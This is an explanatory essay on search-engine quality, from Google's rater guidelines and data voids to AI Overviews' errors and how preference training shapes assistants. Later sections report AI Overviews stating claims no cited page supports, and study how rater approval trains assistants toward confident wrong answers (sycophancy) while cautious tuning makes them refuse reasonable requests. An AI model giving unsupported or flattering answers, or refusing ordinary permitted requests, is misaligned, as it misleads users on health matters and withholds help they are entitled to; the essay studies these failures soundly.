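In March 2017 Google gave its raters an "Upsetting-Offensive" flag for content such as racial slurs, graphic violence and the promotion of hatred against a group. According to Search Engine Land's *Google launches new effort to flag upsetting or offensive content in search*, the rater guidelines used the query "holocaust history" as an example. Raters should flag a white supremacist page that denies the Holocaust but not a factually accurate History Channel page. *Google hopes to improve search quality with 'offensive' flag* (Ortutay, 2017) quotes the instruction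 to use the flag "even if the result satisfies the user intent". Like other ratings, a flag didn't demote the page itself, but it helped engineers and machine-learning systems recognize similar pages.

Google also changed how raters should judge helpfulness when a query seems to invite offensive answers. Previously, a rater might have given Stormfront a good mark on the reasoning that someone who asks whether the Holocaust happened wants to hear that it didn't. Raters now had to assume that such a person wants to learn. A result could earn the second-highest mark only if it came from a trustworthy and factually accurate source, unless the query clearly asked for another viewpoint. Someone who searched for a white supremacist site by name should still find it. This distinction was sensible because a person's doubts about a fact don't justify giving them a false answer.

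Paul Haahr, a senior Google engineer, said the company avoided the term "fake news" because it was too vague, but wanted to target "demonstrably inaccurate information". Google told Search Engine Land that it was directing raters to check more facts and to give sites more credit for being correct than for seeming authoritative. By July, Google's guidelines required the lowest rating for factually inaccurate pages that could harm users, whatever the author's intent, and for non-satirical pages that presented conspiracy theories as fact. Dropping intent from the test made the raters' job easier, because they can look up whether a voting deadline is wrong but can seldom find out whether the author was lying.

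### How many searches were affected

In April 2017 Google announced that it had adjusted its signals to promote authoritative pages and demote low-quality ones, to make results like those in December less likely. It estimated that about 0.25% of daily queries had been returning offensive or clearly misleading content. A month earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Algorithms Now Target Offensive, Upsetting, Inaccurate & Hateful Results* (2017), Haahr had put the share at about 0.1%, and Google didn't explain the difference.

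Google handled trillions of searches a year, so both figures represent a large number of searches. At two trillion a year, 0.25% is five billion. That 0.25% describes the problem before the change, and Google didn't publish a matching figure for afterwards.

Some well-known cases improved. A search for "obama born in kenya" had once returned a fake video of Barack Obama supposedly saying so, but by March 2017 the video no longer appeared in the main results. An offensive page still came first for "white people are inbred". Google had already used early ratings made under the new instructions for the December change, so these mixed results are partly a test of the method.

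In a call with an expert witness, Nayak later used the Holocaust query to explain why variety in search results needs care, according to notes published by the US Department of Justice. He contrasted it with "Michael Jordan". Several well-known people have that name, so varied results help users find the right one. Giving a mixture of answers to whether the Holocaust happened would mean including a false one.

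### Data voids

Stormfront's success is probably a case of what Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft named a data void in 2018. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) use the term for queries with little or no relevant material, or with seriously flawed material. Their harmless example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 people. Most of the first page of results came from services that automatically make a page for every American town. Anyone could easily have reached that first page by writing a few pages about the place and doing some basic search optimization.

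A void can also open suddenly. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Before there was much good reporting, people on Twitter and Reddit linked the town and the gunman's name to Antifa, a loose left-wing movement. Within hours the false claim appeared in Google's suggested searches. Newsweek then published the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". The results page cut it off after "Murders", so the article appeared to confirm the rumor.

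Other voids last for years because only one side uses a phrase. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and first found the site of a white supremacist group. His account of his own motives is weak evidence that the search caused them, but the results for that phrase were poor. After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase and better pages appeared. White nationalists then moved to a different phrase.

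Ranking can't solve this problem, because it only puts existing pages in order. In the earlier example, more weight on authority put the health service above the blog, but only because the health service had written a page. If the blog is the only page on the subject, it comes first at any weight. Removing it doesn't help for long either, because, as Golebiewski and boyd point out, new malicious content easily takes its place unless somebody publishes something good. They don't think search companies can do this alone, and in a later summary they compare data voids to a security vulnerability that needs continuous management.

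In August 2022, Google began showing a notice above some search results when its systems had low confidence in the results' overall quality, but the pages were still available below it. This is similar to an AI assistant declining to answer, except that the assistant can leave out the bad material altogether.

### Health sites and the August 2018 update

On August 1, 2018, Google confirmed a broad update to its main ranking system. Schwartz called it the "Medic" update after he surveyed owners of more than 300 affected sites and found that about two fifths covered health, medicine or fitness. Owners volunteered for the survey, so it probably overstates the share of health sites if their owners were more upset than others. Google said the update wasn't aimed at any one subject. It told owners there was no specific fix and that they could read the rater guidelines for an idea of what it wanted.

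An update that gave more weight to trustworthiness on YMYL (high-stakes) topics would naturally affect health sites most, so both accounts could be true. But Google didn't publish which signals it had changed, or whether the sites that lost visitors had contained more medical errors than the ones that gained them. The survey shows where rankings changed, but not whether readers got better medical information. Bad medical advice can also reach the top through paid placement, as when the Chinese search engine Baidu sold prominent places to hospitals.

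The most helpful response to some queries is something other than a web page. For example, Google shows a box with a suicide helpline when a search suggests that someone may be in danger. Hyung-Jin Kim said it was "incredibly important" to get this right and that "tons of work" had gone into the curves and thresholds behind it, according to call notes that the US Department of Justice published.

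The difficulty is easy to see in a simple model. Let p be the estimated chance that the person is at risk, M the harm of failing to show the box to someone who needs it, and F the cost of showing it to someone who doesn't. Showing the box is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M)

If a missed case is 999 times as bad as an unnecessary box, the threshold is 0.1%, but nobody knows the true ratio. F, the harm from an unnecessary box, is also larger than it looks, because people who see the box whenever they look up a film with "suicide" in its title may learn to ignore it. And p is hard to estimate from a few words. A question about the maximum dose of paracetamol usually comes from someone with a headache, but sometimes it comes from someone considering an overdose.

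Kim also said that Google could adjust how a signal responded to unusual cases after they drew media or public attention. Some repairs, like the one in December 2016, began after a journalist pointed out the problem.

### Do bad results change what people believe?

A false top result matters less if readers recognize that it is false. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions about the Efficacy of Medical Treatments*, tested this by asking 60 people at the University of Waterloo in Canada to decide whether each of ten medical treatments worked. For some treatments, the participants had no search results. For others, they got a page of results that the researchers had filled with mostly correct or mostly incorrect information.

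| Search results | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 65% |
| None | 43% |
| Mostly incorrect | 23% |

Bad results were therefore worse than no search, and the harm they did was about as large as the benefit of good results. The study was small, and its pages of incorrect results were more one-sided than most real search pages. But the difference was large, and random assignment makes it likely that the search results caused it.

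In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, published in Nature, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) studied how web searches affect belief in false news. In their first experiment, Americans judged news articles published within the past 48 hours, which professional fact-checkers also judged. Participants randomly assigned to be encouraged to search online before deciding were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In a second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly rejected a false article, 17.6% believed it after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had initially believed one corrected themselves.

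Data voids seem to explain much of this. In a later experiment, the researchers recorded participants' queries and results. Of the searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten, compared with 21% of other searches. One false headline warned of an "engineered famine". Reliable sites cover famine but had little reason to use that phrase, so people who copied it into a search mostly found sites that endorsed the claim.

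The researchers didn't randomly assign the wording of the queries, and people who copy headlines may differ from others in ways that also affect their results. The finding also concerns fresh news, for which good coverage is scarcest. It shows that an instruction to "check it online" can backfire, but not that looking up the dose of a common drug makes people more likely to get it wrong. An assistant that turns a user's false claim directly into a search query could have the same problem.

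### A measure that subtracts harm

If wrong results are worse than none, a search engine's score should fall when it shows them. For its separate help and harm scores, the TREC competition on health misinformation used a measure called compatibility, which compares an engine's ranking with an ideal list of helpful pages or of harmful ones:

C = Σ pⁱ⁻¹aᵢ / (the same sum for a perfect match)

Here aᵢ is the fraction of the engine's first i results that are also in the first i places on the ideal list. The number p, often 0.95, makes lower positions count for less. The final score is C for the helpful list minus C for the harmful one.

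If a search engine ranks two helpful pages (H1 and H2) and two harmful ones (X1 and X2) in the order H1, X1, H2, X2, it scores 0.91 for help and 0.67 for harm, a difference of about 0.25. If two irrelevant pages replace the harmful ones, the help score stays at 0.91 but the harm score drops to zero, so the difference rises to 0.91. A measure like nDCG, which scores both harmful and irrelevant pages as zero, would rate the two rankings as equal.

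Subtracting the scores gives help and harm equal weight, which is a value judgment. An engine that shows nothing gets zero, which may be too low or too high for questions about poisoning or overdose, depending on what the user does next. The measure also requires raters who know which pages are wrong, so it costs far more than rating relevance.

### Scoring sites by their facts

In 2015, Google researchers described a way to estimate correctness without asking people about each page. Their paper *Knowledge-Based Trust* starts with 2.8 billion simple three-part statements, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", which sixteen programs extracted from the web. The paper found that accuracy and PageRank were almost unrelated.

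The method judges a site's accuracy by whether its facts are correct, and judges whether a fact is probably correct by the accuracy of the sites that state it. To handle this circularity, the software starts with a guess, such as an accuracy of 0.8 for every site, and uses it to estimate how likely each fact is to be true. It then sets each site's accuracy to the average probability that its facts are correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

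In the basic version, if a question has n possible false answers, a site with accuracy A multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by nA/(1 − A). Suppose n is 10, and one site with an accuracy of 0.95 gives one answer while two sites with an accuracy of 0.5 agree on another. The accurate site multiplies the odds of its answer by 190. The other two multiply the odds of theirs by 10 each, or 100 together. The software therefore rates the accurate site's answer as more likely, which is already an improvement on counting votes, since a vote count would pick the other answer.

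The programs that extract the facts make far more mistakes than the sites do. In one example from the paper, four pages say that Obama is American, two say that he is Kenyan, and two don't mention his nationality. Five programs read all eight pages and together report "American" 12 times and "Kenyan" 12 times. The paper's main improvement was to estimate the reliability of the programs as well as of the sites. Three of the programs mostly give the same answers, so the software can attribute many of the "Kenyan" reports to reading errors instead of to the pages.

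The researchers could score about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, which were only about 6% of the pages and 22% of the sites they had started with. For more than a billion pages, the programs had found just one fact.

The method also did much better when its starting accuracies came from Freebase, a large external database of facts, instead of a default. Its score for separating true statements from false ones rose from 0.439 to 0.693, where 1 is perfect. Part of this gain may not be real, because Freebase also supplied more than half of the answers used in the test.

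Copying is a more basic weakness. In the example above, a third site with an accuracy of 0.5 would raise the factor for the wrong answer from 100 to 1,000, enough to outweigh the accurate site. That makes sense if the three sites did their own research, but not if two copied from the first. The researchers said that existing methods for detecting copying needed more work before they could handle billions of sources. A site could also raise its score with trivial facts. When the researchers checked 100 high-scoring sites by hand, 12 failed because too many of their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site's statements that its films were in Hindi.

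Many medical facts don't fit into three parts either. For example, the right dose of paracetamol depends on the person's weight, the strength of the tablets and what else the person has taken. The paper doesn't report that Google used the method in live search, and Google's 2019 white paper suggests it didn't. The idea wasn't ready to be a complete ranking system in 2015, but it looks more promising as an extra signal for simple facts than Google's continued reliance on authority would suggest.

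### When the authorities are wrong

Critics object that favoring authoritative sources makes it harder to find people who are right before the institutions are. Early in the Covid pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) was clearly wrong about how the virus spread. From January 2020, Google put WHO information at the top of results for searches about the virus. On March 28, the WHO posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." Specialists in airborne particles disagreed, and in July, 239 scientists supported *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, an appeal by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton. By 2021, the WHO accepted in its public advice that the virus could spread through the air beyond close range. This mattered because people who fear only large droplets will keep their distance but may not open a window.

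Small expert sites also risk being ranked too low. Most of the sites that the *Knowledge-Based Trust* researchers judged trustworthy by hand had a PageRank in the lower half of the scale. A system that relied mainly on links would tend to rank these sites low despite their accuracy. The researchers didn't check where the sites appeared in Google's results, which also depend on many other signals.

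Google usually replied that authoritative sites publish fewer falsehoods, which is very plausible for health, although Google offered no data. In March 2020, both aerosol scientists and sellers of fake cures contradicted the WHO, so a search engine that promoted dissent in general would have promoted both. Promoting only the scientists would have required a way to tell who was right.

Google could, however, have judged authority by specific subject. Many of the scientists who signed the appeal had better credentials in the physics of airborne particles than the officials they criticized, which would have given Google reason to show their work near the WHO's advice. Nobody outside Google has published a record of where their pages ranked that spring, so the case proves that an authority's confident statement was wrong but not that Google hid the correction.

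### The missing measurement

Google hasn't published evidence that its changes between 2016 and 2022 made its results more accurate. It reported how many experiments it ran and what share of queries had a problem. Its internal scores include reliability, but they come from raters with limited time and usually no specialist training. Results for a few notorious queries did improve, which is encouraging, but journalists had chosen those queries because their results were bad, and some would have improved anyway as new pages appeared.

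A proper test would take a fixed sample of questions about health, money and voting, save the top results before and after each ranking change, and have specialists check their accuracy without knowing which version they came from. Outsiders can't easily do this for past updates because they don't have the old results pages or the old ranking system. Google could have done it, because it already ran old and new versions side by side for its raters. If it also had specialists check the facts, it has not published the findings.

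## From one highlighted passage to a written answer, 2014–2026

In 2014 Google began putting a passage from one web page in a box, which it calls a featured snippet, above the other results for some searches. An ordinary result gives the page's title and then a short description, while a featured snippet puts the description first, as Google explained in 2018. According to Google's help page, the box appears when Google's systems predict that a short piece of a website can answer the question. Software picks the passage from the pages it has found. The format suits phones and voice assistants, which have little or no room for a list.

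Ranking errors do more harm when readers get a single answer instead of a list. Suppose a good page is in the top ten for 95 of 100 questions but in first place for only 70. A patient reader of the list can find good answers to 95 questions, while someone who sees only a passage from the top page gets good answers to 70 and can't easily tell which ones are good.

The passage chosen can also depend on how people phrase the question. Wordtracker's *Google Featured Snippets* discusses an example from Google. People who ask whether reptiles make good pets and people who ask whether they make bad ones want to know the same thing, but the two wordings brought up different snippets.

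### The false snippets of 2017

In early 2017, Google listed several US presidents as members of the Ku Klux Klan, although there was no conclusive evidence against any of them, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s “One True Answer” problem*. Soon after, the BBC journalist Rory Cellan-Jones asked a Google Home speaker whether Barack Obama was planning a coup. He heard that Obama was planning a "Communist coup d'etat at the end of his term", Fortune (2017) reported. Danny Sullivan, then still a journalist, asked his own speaker whether Republicans were fascist and heard "Yes, Republicans equals Nazis". Google blamed featured snippets for both answers. A speaker reads out only one passage, so neither man had a second result to compare it with.

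Some of these questions were data voids, like the one that let Stormfront reach the top. NDTV's example was a rumor that Hillary Clinton had a drinking problem. Many articles hinted at the rumor or spread it and few examined it critically, so searches turned up many bad answers. A flat yes also fits in a small box better than an explanation of why the question is mistaken.

Google was reluctant to repair snippets one at a time. A search for "can a sitting president be arrested" brought up a doctored picture of Obama with his hands behind his back in front of police officers. Google engineer Paul Haahr apologized to the person who complained but said he couldn't address individual problems, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Lead* (2017).

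In August 2022 Google announced two broader remedies. The first concerns the callout, a few words in larger type above the snippet. According to Google, an AI model called MUM checks whether the callout is consistent with other high-quality pages, even if their wording differs. A callout of "4 grams" for the daily paracetamol limit should therefore pass whether other health sites write 4 grams, 4,000mg or eight 500mg tablets. This checks the content itself, which goes further than trusting a page because of who published it. But it covers only the callout, so the passage underneath could still omit the lower limit for people who weigh less than 50kg. It also needs several good pages on the same point, which a data void doesn't have.

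The second remedy was to show fewer snippets for questions with a false premise, such as "When did Napoleon land on the Moon?" Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM* reported that Google cut these snippets by 40%. That figure doesn't measure whether the remaining snippets corrected the premise or went along with it.

### Rocks and glue

In May 2024 Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. For each overview, a language model works with Google's ranking systems to find relevant pages, then writes a summary with links to them. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of overviews that recommended eating rocks and using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

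Google soon published an explanation, *AI Overviews*. Before the screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and few web pages discussed the question seriously. A geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the overview linked to it. The glue advice came from jokes and trolling on discussion forums. Google said many other screenshots were fake, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

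In the rocks case, the model repeated what its source said, but the source was a joke, and the summary left out the clues that would have let a human reader recognize it as one. The answer would have scored well on a test that checked only whether its claims matched the source.

Google argued that AI Overviews generally don't make things up, because it built them to show only information "backed up by top web results". It blamed most errors on misread queries, misread language or a lack of good pages. It reported that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets in its own tests, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

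Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries, less use of satire and forum content, and further limits on when overviews appear for health questions. These were sensible fixes for the answers about rocks and glue. Most of them affect which pages the model uses and when an overview appears, so they do less to stop the model from adding its own claims to what good pages say.

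Google also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the figure isn't an error rate. An overview with the wrong date for a battle wouldn't count as a violation.

### The liver tests

In January 2026 a Guardian investigation found that overviews were putting people at risk with false and misleading health information (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). In one case, an overview gave people who searched for the normal range for liver blood tests a set of numbers that didn't account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality (TechBriefly, 2026). Someone with serious liver disease could therefore compare a test result with the wrong range and conclude that they were healthy.

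Google then removed the overviews for two queries, one about the normal range for "liver blood tests" and one about "liver function tests". Gizmodo (2026) confirmed two days after the report that both were gone. But the Guardian found that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still triggered an overview, at least at first. Google wouldn't comment on individual removals but told the newspaper it acts when overviews lack context or fall short of its policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

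Blocking individual queries is a weak defense because people can ask the same thing in so many ways. Three words for normal (normal, healthy, reference), three for range (range, level, values), four names for the test and three ways to begin the sentence make 108 questions. Blocking two leaves 106 for the same model to answer from the same web pages. Rewordings had also got around Google's repair of its Holocaust results in 2016.

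Someone also has to notice the error first. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no way to report it. The second claim is too strong for Google, which says it monitors feedback on overviews. But a patient who was wrongly reassured by an overview has no reason to send feedback, and a journalist can check only a few queries.

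Checking and approving an answer doesn't work for long either, because the text keeps changing. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared overviews for the same query on different days. Only 0.06% of the pairs had identical wording, and 0.24% cited exactly the same pages. These were trending queries, where the news changes, so overviews on liver tests may be steadier. Still, a doctor who approves an overview can't assume that patients will see the same one the next day.

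Google was right to take down the liver answers quickly. It could also have blocked or corrected the answers to every query with the same meaning, then tested the fix on rewordings nobody had complained about. Google had said in 2024 that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one, so the failure on "lft reference range" is harder to excuse.

### Checking 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues also measured how often AI Overviews appear and whether the cited pages support them. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, they collected the queries trending in the United States in 19 categories, then typed them into Google from a fresh browser with no search history. Of 55,393 searches, 13.7% produced an AI Overview.

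The rate was much higher for questions, at 64.7%, and reached 84.3% for questions that began with "how". It was 26.6% for health and only 7.5% for politics, where Google says it is cautious. More than half of the searches were about sports, so the 13.7% rate isn't an estimate for Google as a whole.

The researchers then downloaded the cited pages. They had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into single facts and look for each fact in the full text of every page that the overview cited. This produced 98,020 verdicts:

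| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. For example, one overview listed AXS as a place to buy tickets for the Coachella festival, though none of its sources mentioned the site. Another described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The unsupported claims were spread across many overviews. About 42% of overviews had support for every claim, and fewer than 3% lacked support for most of theirs.

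Two people checked 100 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 98, so the model judged the text it had well. But weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded them, which made correct forecasts look unsupported, and the researchers couldn't read Facebook, YouTube and similar sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The true share for these queries is probably between the two.

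### Unsupported and false

An unsupported claim can still be true. An overview might correctly give the paracetamol limit as 4 grams but cite a page about cold remedies that doesn't mention the limit. The reader gets the right number but can't confirm it by following the link.

This seems to happen often. Oumi, an AI company, tested overviews for the New York Times with SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. By early 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 model was writing the overviews, about 91% contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. Gemini 3 was more accurate than Gemini 2, but its answers were harder to verify because the share of correct answers without full support had risen from 37% to 56%, The Decoder reported.

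Google replied that the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson objected that people don't search for questions like these and that some of the answers in the set are wrong. The first objection is fair if anyone uses the 91% as an estimate for ordinary searches. Neither objection explains why support fell between two rounds that used the same set of questions.

Oumi's method has a different weakness. Oumi assumed that the model had seen only the cited passages, so a fact two paragraphs further down the page could count as unsupported. Xu and colleagues searched whole pages, which probably explains part of the gap between their 11% of unsupported claims and Oumi's 33%, although the questions also differed. Oumi sells tools for building models like the one that judged the claims, so it has an interest in finding a problem.

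### Does a source's authority carry over?

Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1, using a scale that combines several sets of ratings of news sites by experts and the public. Pages cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.645 for everything on the first page of results. Social media and other sites with user-written content made up 14% of overview citations, compared with 41% of first-page links.

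That comparison favors the overviews because it averages over the whole page of results, including the weak ones at the bottom, while readers mostly look at the top few. A separate measure, based on how news sites link to one another, showed no clear difference. Even so, the model mostly drew on respectable pages.

More credible sources didn't make the summaries more faithful. The correlation between source credibility and the share of supported claims was about 0.045, so credibility accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in support.

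This matters because search companies had long used authority as a proxy for accuracy, with extra weight on it for high-stakes topics. A featured snippet at least has the accuracy of the passage it copies. A written answer can contain claims from no source at all. If s is the share of claims that the sources support, a is how often supported claims are true, and u is how often the others are true, then

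accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × u

If s = 0.89, as in the study, and we assume that a = 0.90 and u = 0.60, the answer's accuracy is 0.89 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.60, or about 87%. Better sources that raise a to 0.98 would bring it to about 94%, a worthwhile gain. But even perfect sources would leave it just under 96%, because they don't affect the other 11% of claims. To improve accuracy further, developers have to check the answer's sentences against the pages.

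The correlation comes from overviews whose sources Google had already selected, so it doesn't show what would happen with really bad sources. The rocks answer shows that faithfully summarizing a bad page produces a bad answer.

### Health questions in September 2026

Health is the best place to test whether search's standards carry over to AI-written answers, because Google's standards are strictest there. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in health overviews, the highest share of any category. But their sample included only 74 health overviews, on trending topics, and people with a medical problem usually ask longer, more personal questions.

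*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,611 such questions in mid-September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, for which physicians wrote the criteria that gain or lose each answer marks. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, so Google evidently hadn't responded to the liver tests by withdrawing overviews from health in general.

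The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary results. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of those results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations, and the NHS supplied 3.1% of the results but 1.5% of the citations. WebMD, a commercial publisher, had a larger share of the citations (2.0%) than of the results (1.4%). The ordinary results did better on four of six standard signs of a trustworthy health page, such as disclosure of funding, though the differences were small. These findings appear to contradict Xu and colleagues, but they compared citations with the whole first page and rated whole sites instead of single pages.

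About 9% of the overviews cited no sources. The share was 17.6% for questions the researchers classed as high-risk and 6.4% for low-risk ones. Long questions explain much of this difference. Among short questions, the share was 7.5% for high-risk and 4.3% for low-risk.

Software judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements it could check. It was stricter than people were. In a sample of 100 statements, it accepted 76.1% of those that people found supported and wrongly accepted 9.1% of the rest. If x is the true share of supported statements, then

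0.761x + 0.091(1 − x) = 0.471

which gives x = 0.567. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 45% to 69%. In one unsupported statement, an overview told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

Even 69% is far below the 94.8% that Xu and colleagues found. Harder questions probably explain some of the difference. Agnoli and colleagues also accepted support only from the pages attached to each statement, while Xu and colleagues accepted it from any page the overview cited.

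Graded by GPT-4.1, the overviews earned 54.2% of the physicians' points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for omissions, which is a partly unfair measure because the overviews are shorter than the chatbot answers for which the physicians wrote the lists. The outright errors are more worrying. Of the 2,065 overviews for which the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% made at least one such claim, such as checking a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews did much better on emergencies, where 94.9% directed people to medical care with the right urgency.

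An overview's score for accuracy and completeness had almost no relationship to whether its sources supported it, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations 39.2%. The score was also only weakly related to the quality of the cited pages, with a correlation of 0.10 under one set of quality criteria and −0.05 under the other.

The model may be answering mainly from its training, with citations that add little or that the system finds afterwards. Or the pages may be out of date, in which case even faithful summaries would lose points. Agnoli and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. Finding out would take an experiment in which the same model answers the same questions with and without the retrieved pages.

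They recommend that Google prioritize academic and government sites in overviews, and turn overviews off when questions become too complex or risky. The first change would make the links more useful to anyone who opens them, but their own correlations suggest it would barely improve the answers. Turning overviews off would prevent more errors but also remove most of the correct advice to seek emergency care. Google should therefore first test what people do without an overview.

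## Ratings and user approval as training signals for assistants, 2022–2026

Preference training starts from judgments much like the ones Google's search raters make. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes an influential version of the method, which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into an early assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments.

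### From comparisons to a trained assistant

OpenAI trained the assistant in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good replies to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the pairwise comparisons in these rankings, 36 for a ranking of nine replies, to train a reward model to score replies to a prompt. In the last step, the assistant answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored its replies. OpenAI used the scores to adjust the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

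The reward model learns through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one reply to the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B. If they are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. For each comparison in the data, the loss is −ln P for the reply the rater chose. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model gave that reply a 73% chance, and 1.31 if it gave only a 27% chance, in which case the software corrects the scores more strongly.

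An assistant could drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model that the first step produced. With perfect training, the result has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use in their analysis:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With β at zero, nothing changes.

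Raters preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks like summarizing, where a reply should use only the text provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters often like accurate replies, so training on their approval can improve accuracy too, but it risks reducing accuracy when they prefer an inaccurate reply.

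### OpenAI's instructions to its raters

OpenAI asked its contractors to look for replies that were helpful, truthful and harmless. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". OpenAI therefore trained the reward model on a different standard from the one it used to judge the result.

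Ouyang and colleagues explained that prioritizing truthfulness in training would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse to answer. Different uses carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse harmless requests. Most prompts also did not ask for facts. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, and open questions about 12%.

The instructions for the final evaluations contained a rule similar to Google's YMYL standard. Raters could prefer a slightly less truthful reply if it was much more helpful, but not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical or legal advice, therapy or loan applications. This sensible rule would have done more good if it had been applied to the training data, where it could have shaped the model's behavior.

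Two contractors who had produced training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. That is good for a task that leaves so much to personal taste, but agreement doesn't show that the contractors were right about the facts.

### When raters miss the error

Suppose someone asks about the maximum dose of a little-known drug. One reply gives the correct dose and mentions some uncertainty. The other confidently gives a wrong dose. A rater spots the error with probability p and then chooses the correct reply. A rater who doesn't spot it prefers the confident reply 70% of the time. The correct reply therefore wins with probability

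p + 0.3(1 − p)

If the correct reply always wins when raters catch the error, and wins 30% of the time when they miss it, then raters who catch one error in five will pick the correct reply 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 44% of the time. Whenever raters catch fewer than about 29% of errors (0.2/0.7), the incorrect reply wins more often than the correct one in the training data.

With a 44% win rate, the reward model learns to score the correct reply ln(0.44/0.56) = −0.24 relative to the wrong one. That looks harmless, but training multiplies it. If the assistant gave the correct reply 80% of the time before preference training, the formula for perfect training gives these results:

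| Training pressure (β) | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 26% |

A search rater's mistake mainly distorts a measurement, but here the assistant learns to make the mistake itself.

As in search, hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't help, and taking a majority vote makes the result worse. If five raters judge independently and each chooses the correct reply 44% of the time, the majority chooses it only 39% of the time. Expert rubrics are meant to raise p, which does help. At p = 0.8, the correct reply wins 86% of comparisons.

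### How tone hides errors

The example depends on how often raters catch errors, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides some evidence on this. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious, while others left the tone unspecified. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked a smaller set of replies themselves.

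| Tone | Replies with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative replies, which actually contained the most. If the ratio is a rough guide to p, the ordinary tone is close to the worked example. The correct reply would win only about 36% of comparisons with the authoritative tone, and about 70% with the cautious tone. The true values of p may be lower, because some of what the crowdworkers marked as errors probably wasn't wrong. The researchers weren't independent fact-checkers, but their checks would have to be badly wrong to reverse such a large difference.

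Training an assistant to sound cautious isn't a complete solution. The cautious instruction raised the share of replies that refused a reasonable request from 3.5% to 24%. In a separate test, other crowdworkers gave each reply a single quality score. Refusals lowered that score more than any other fault did, and much more than factual errors did. Training on such scores would usually reward an assistant more for guessing than for saying it doesn't know.

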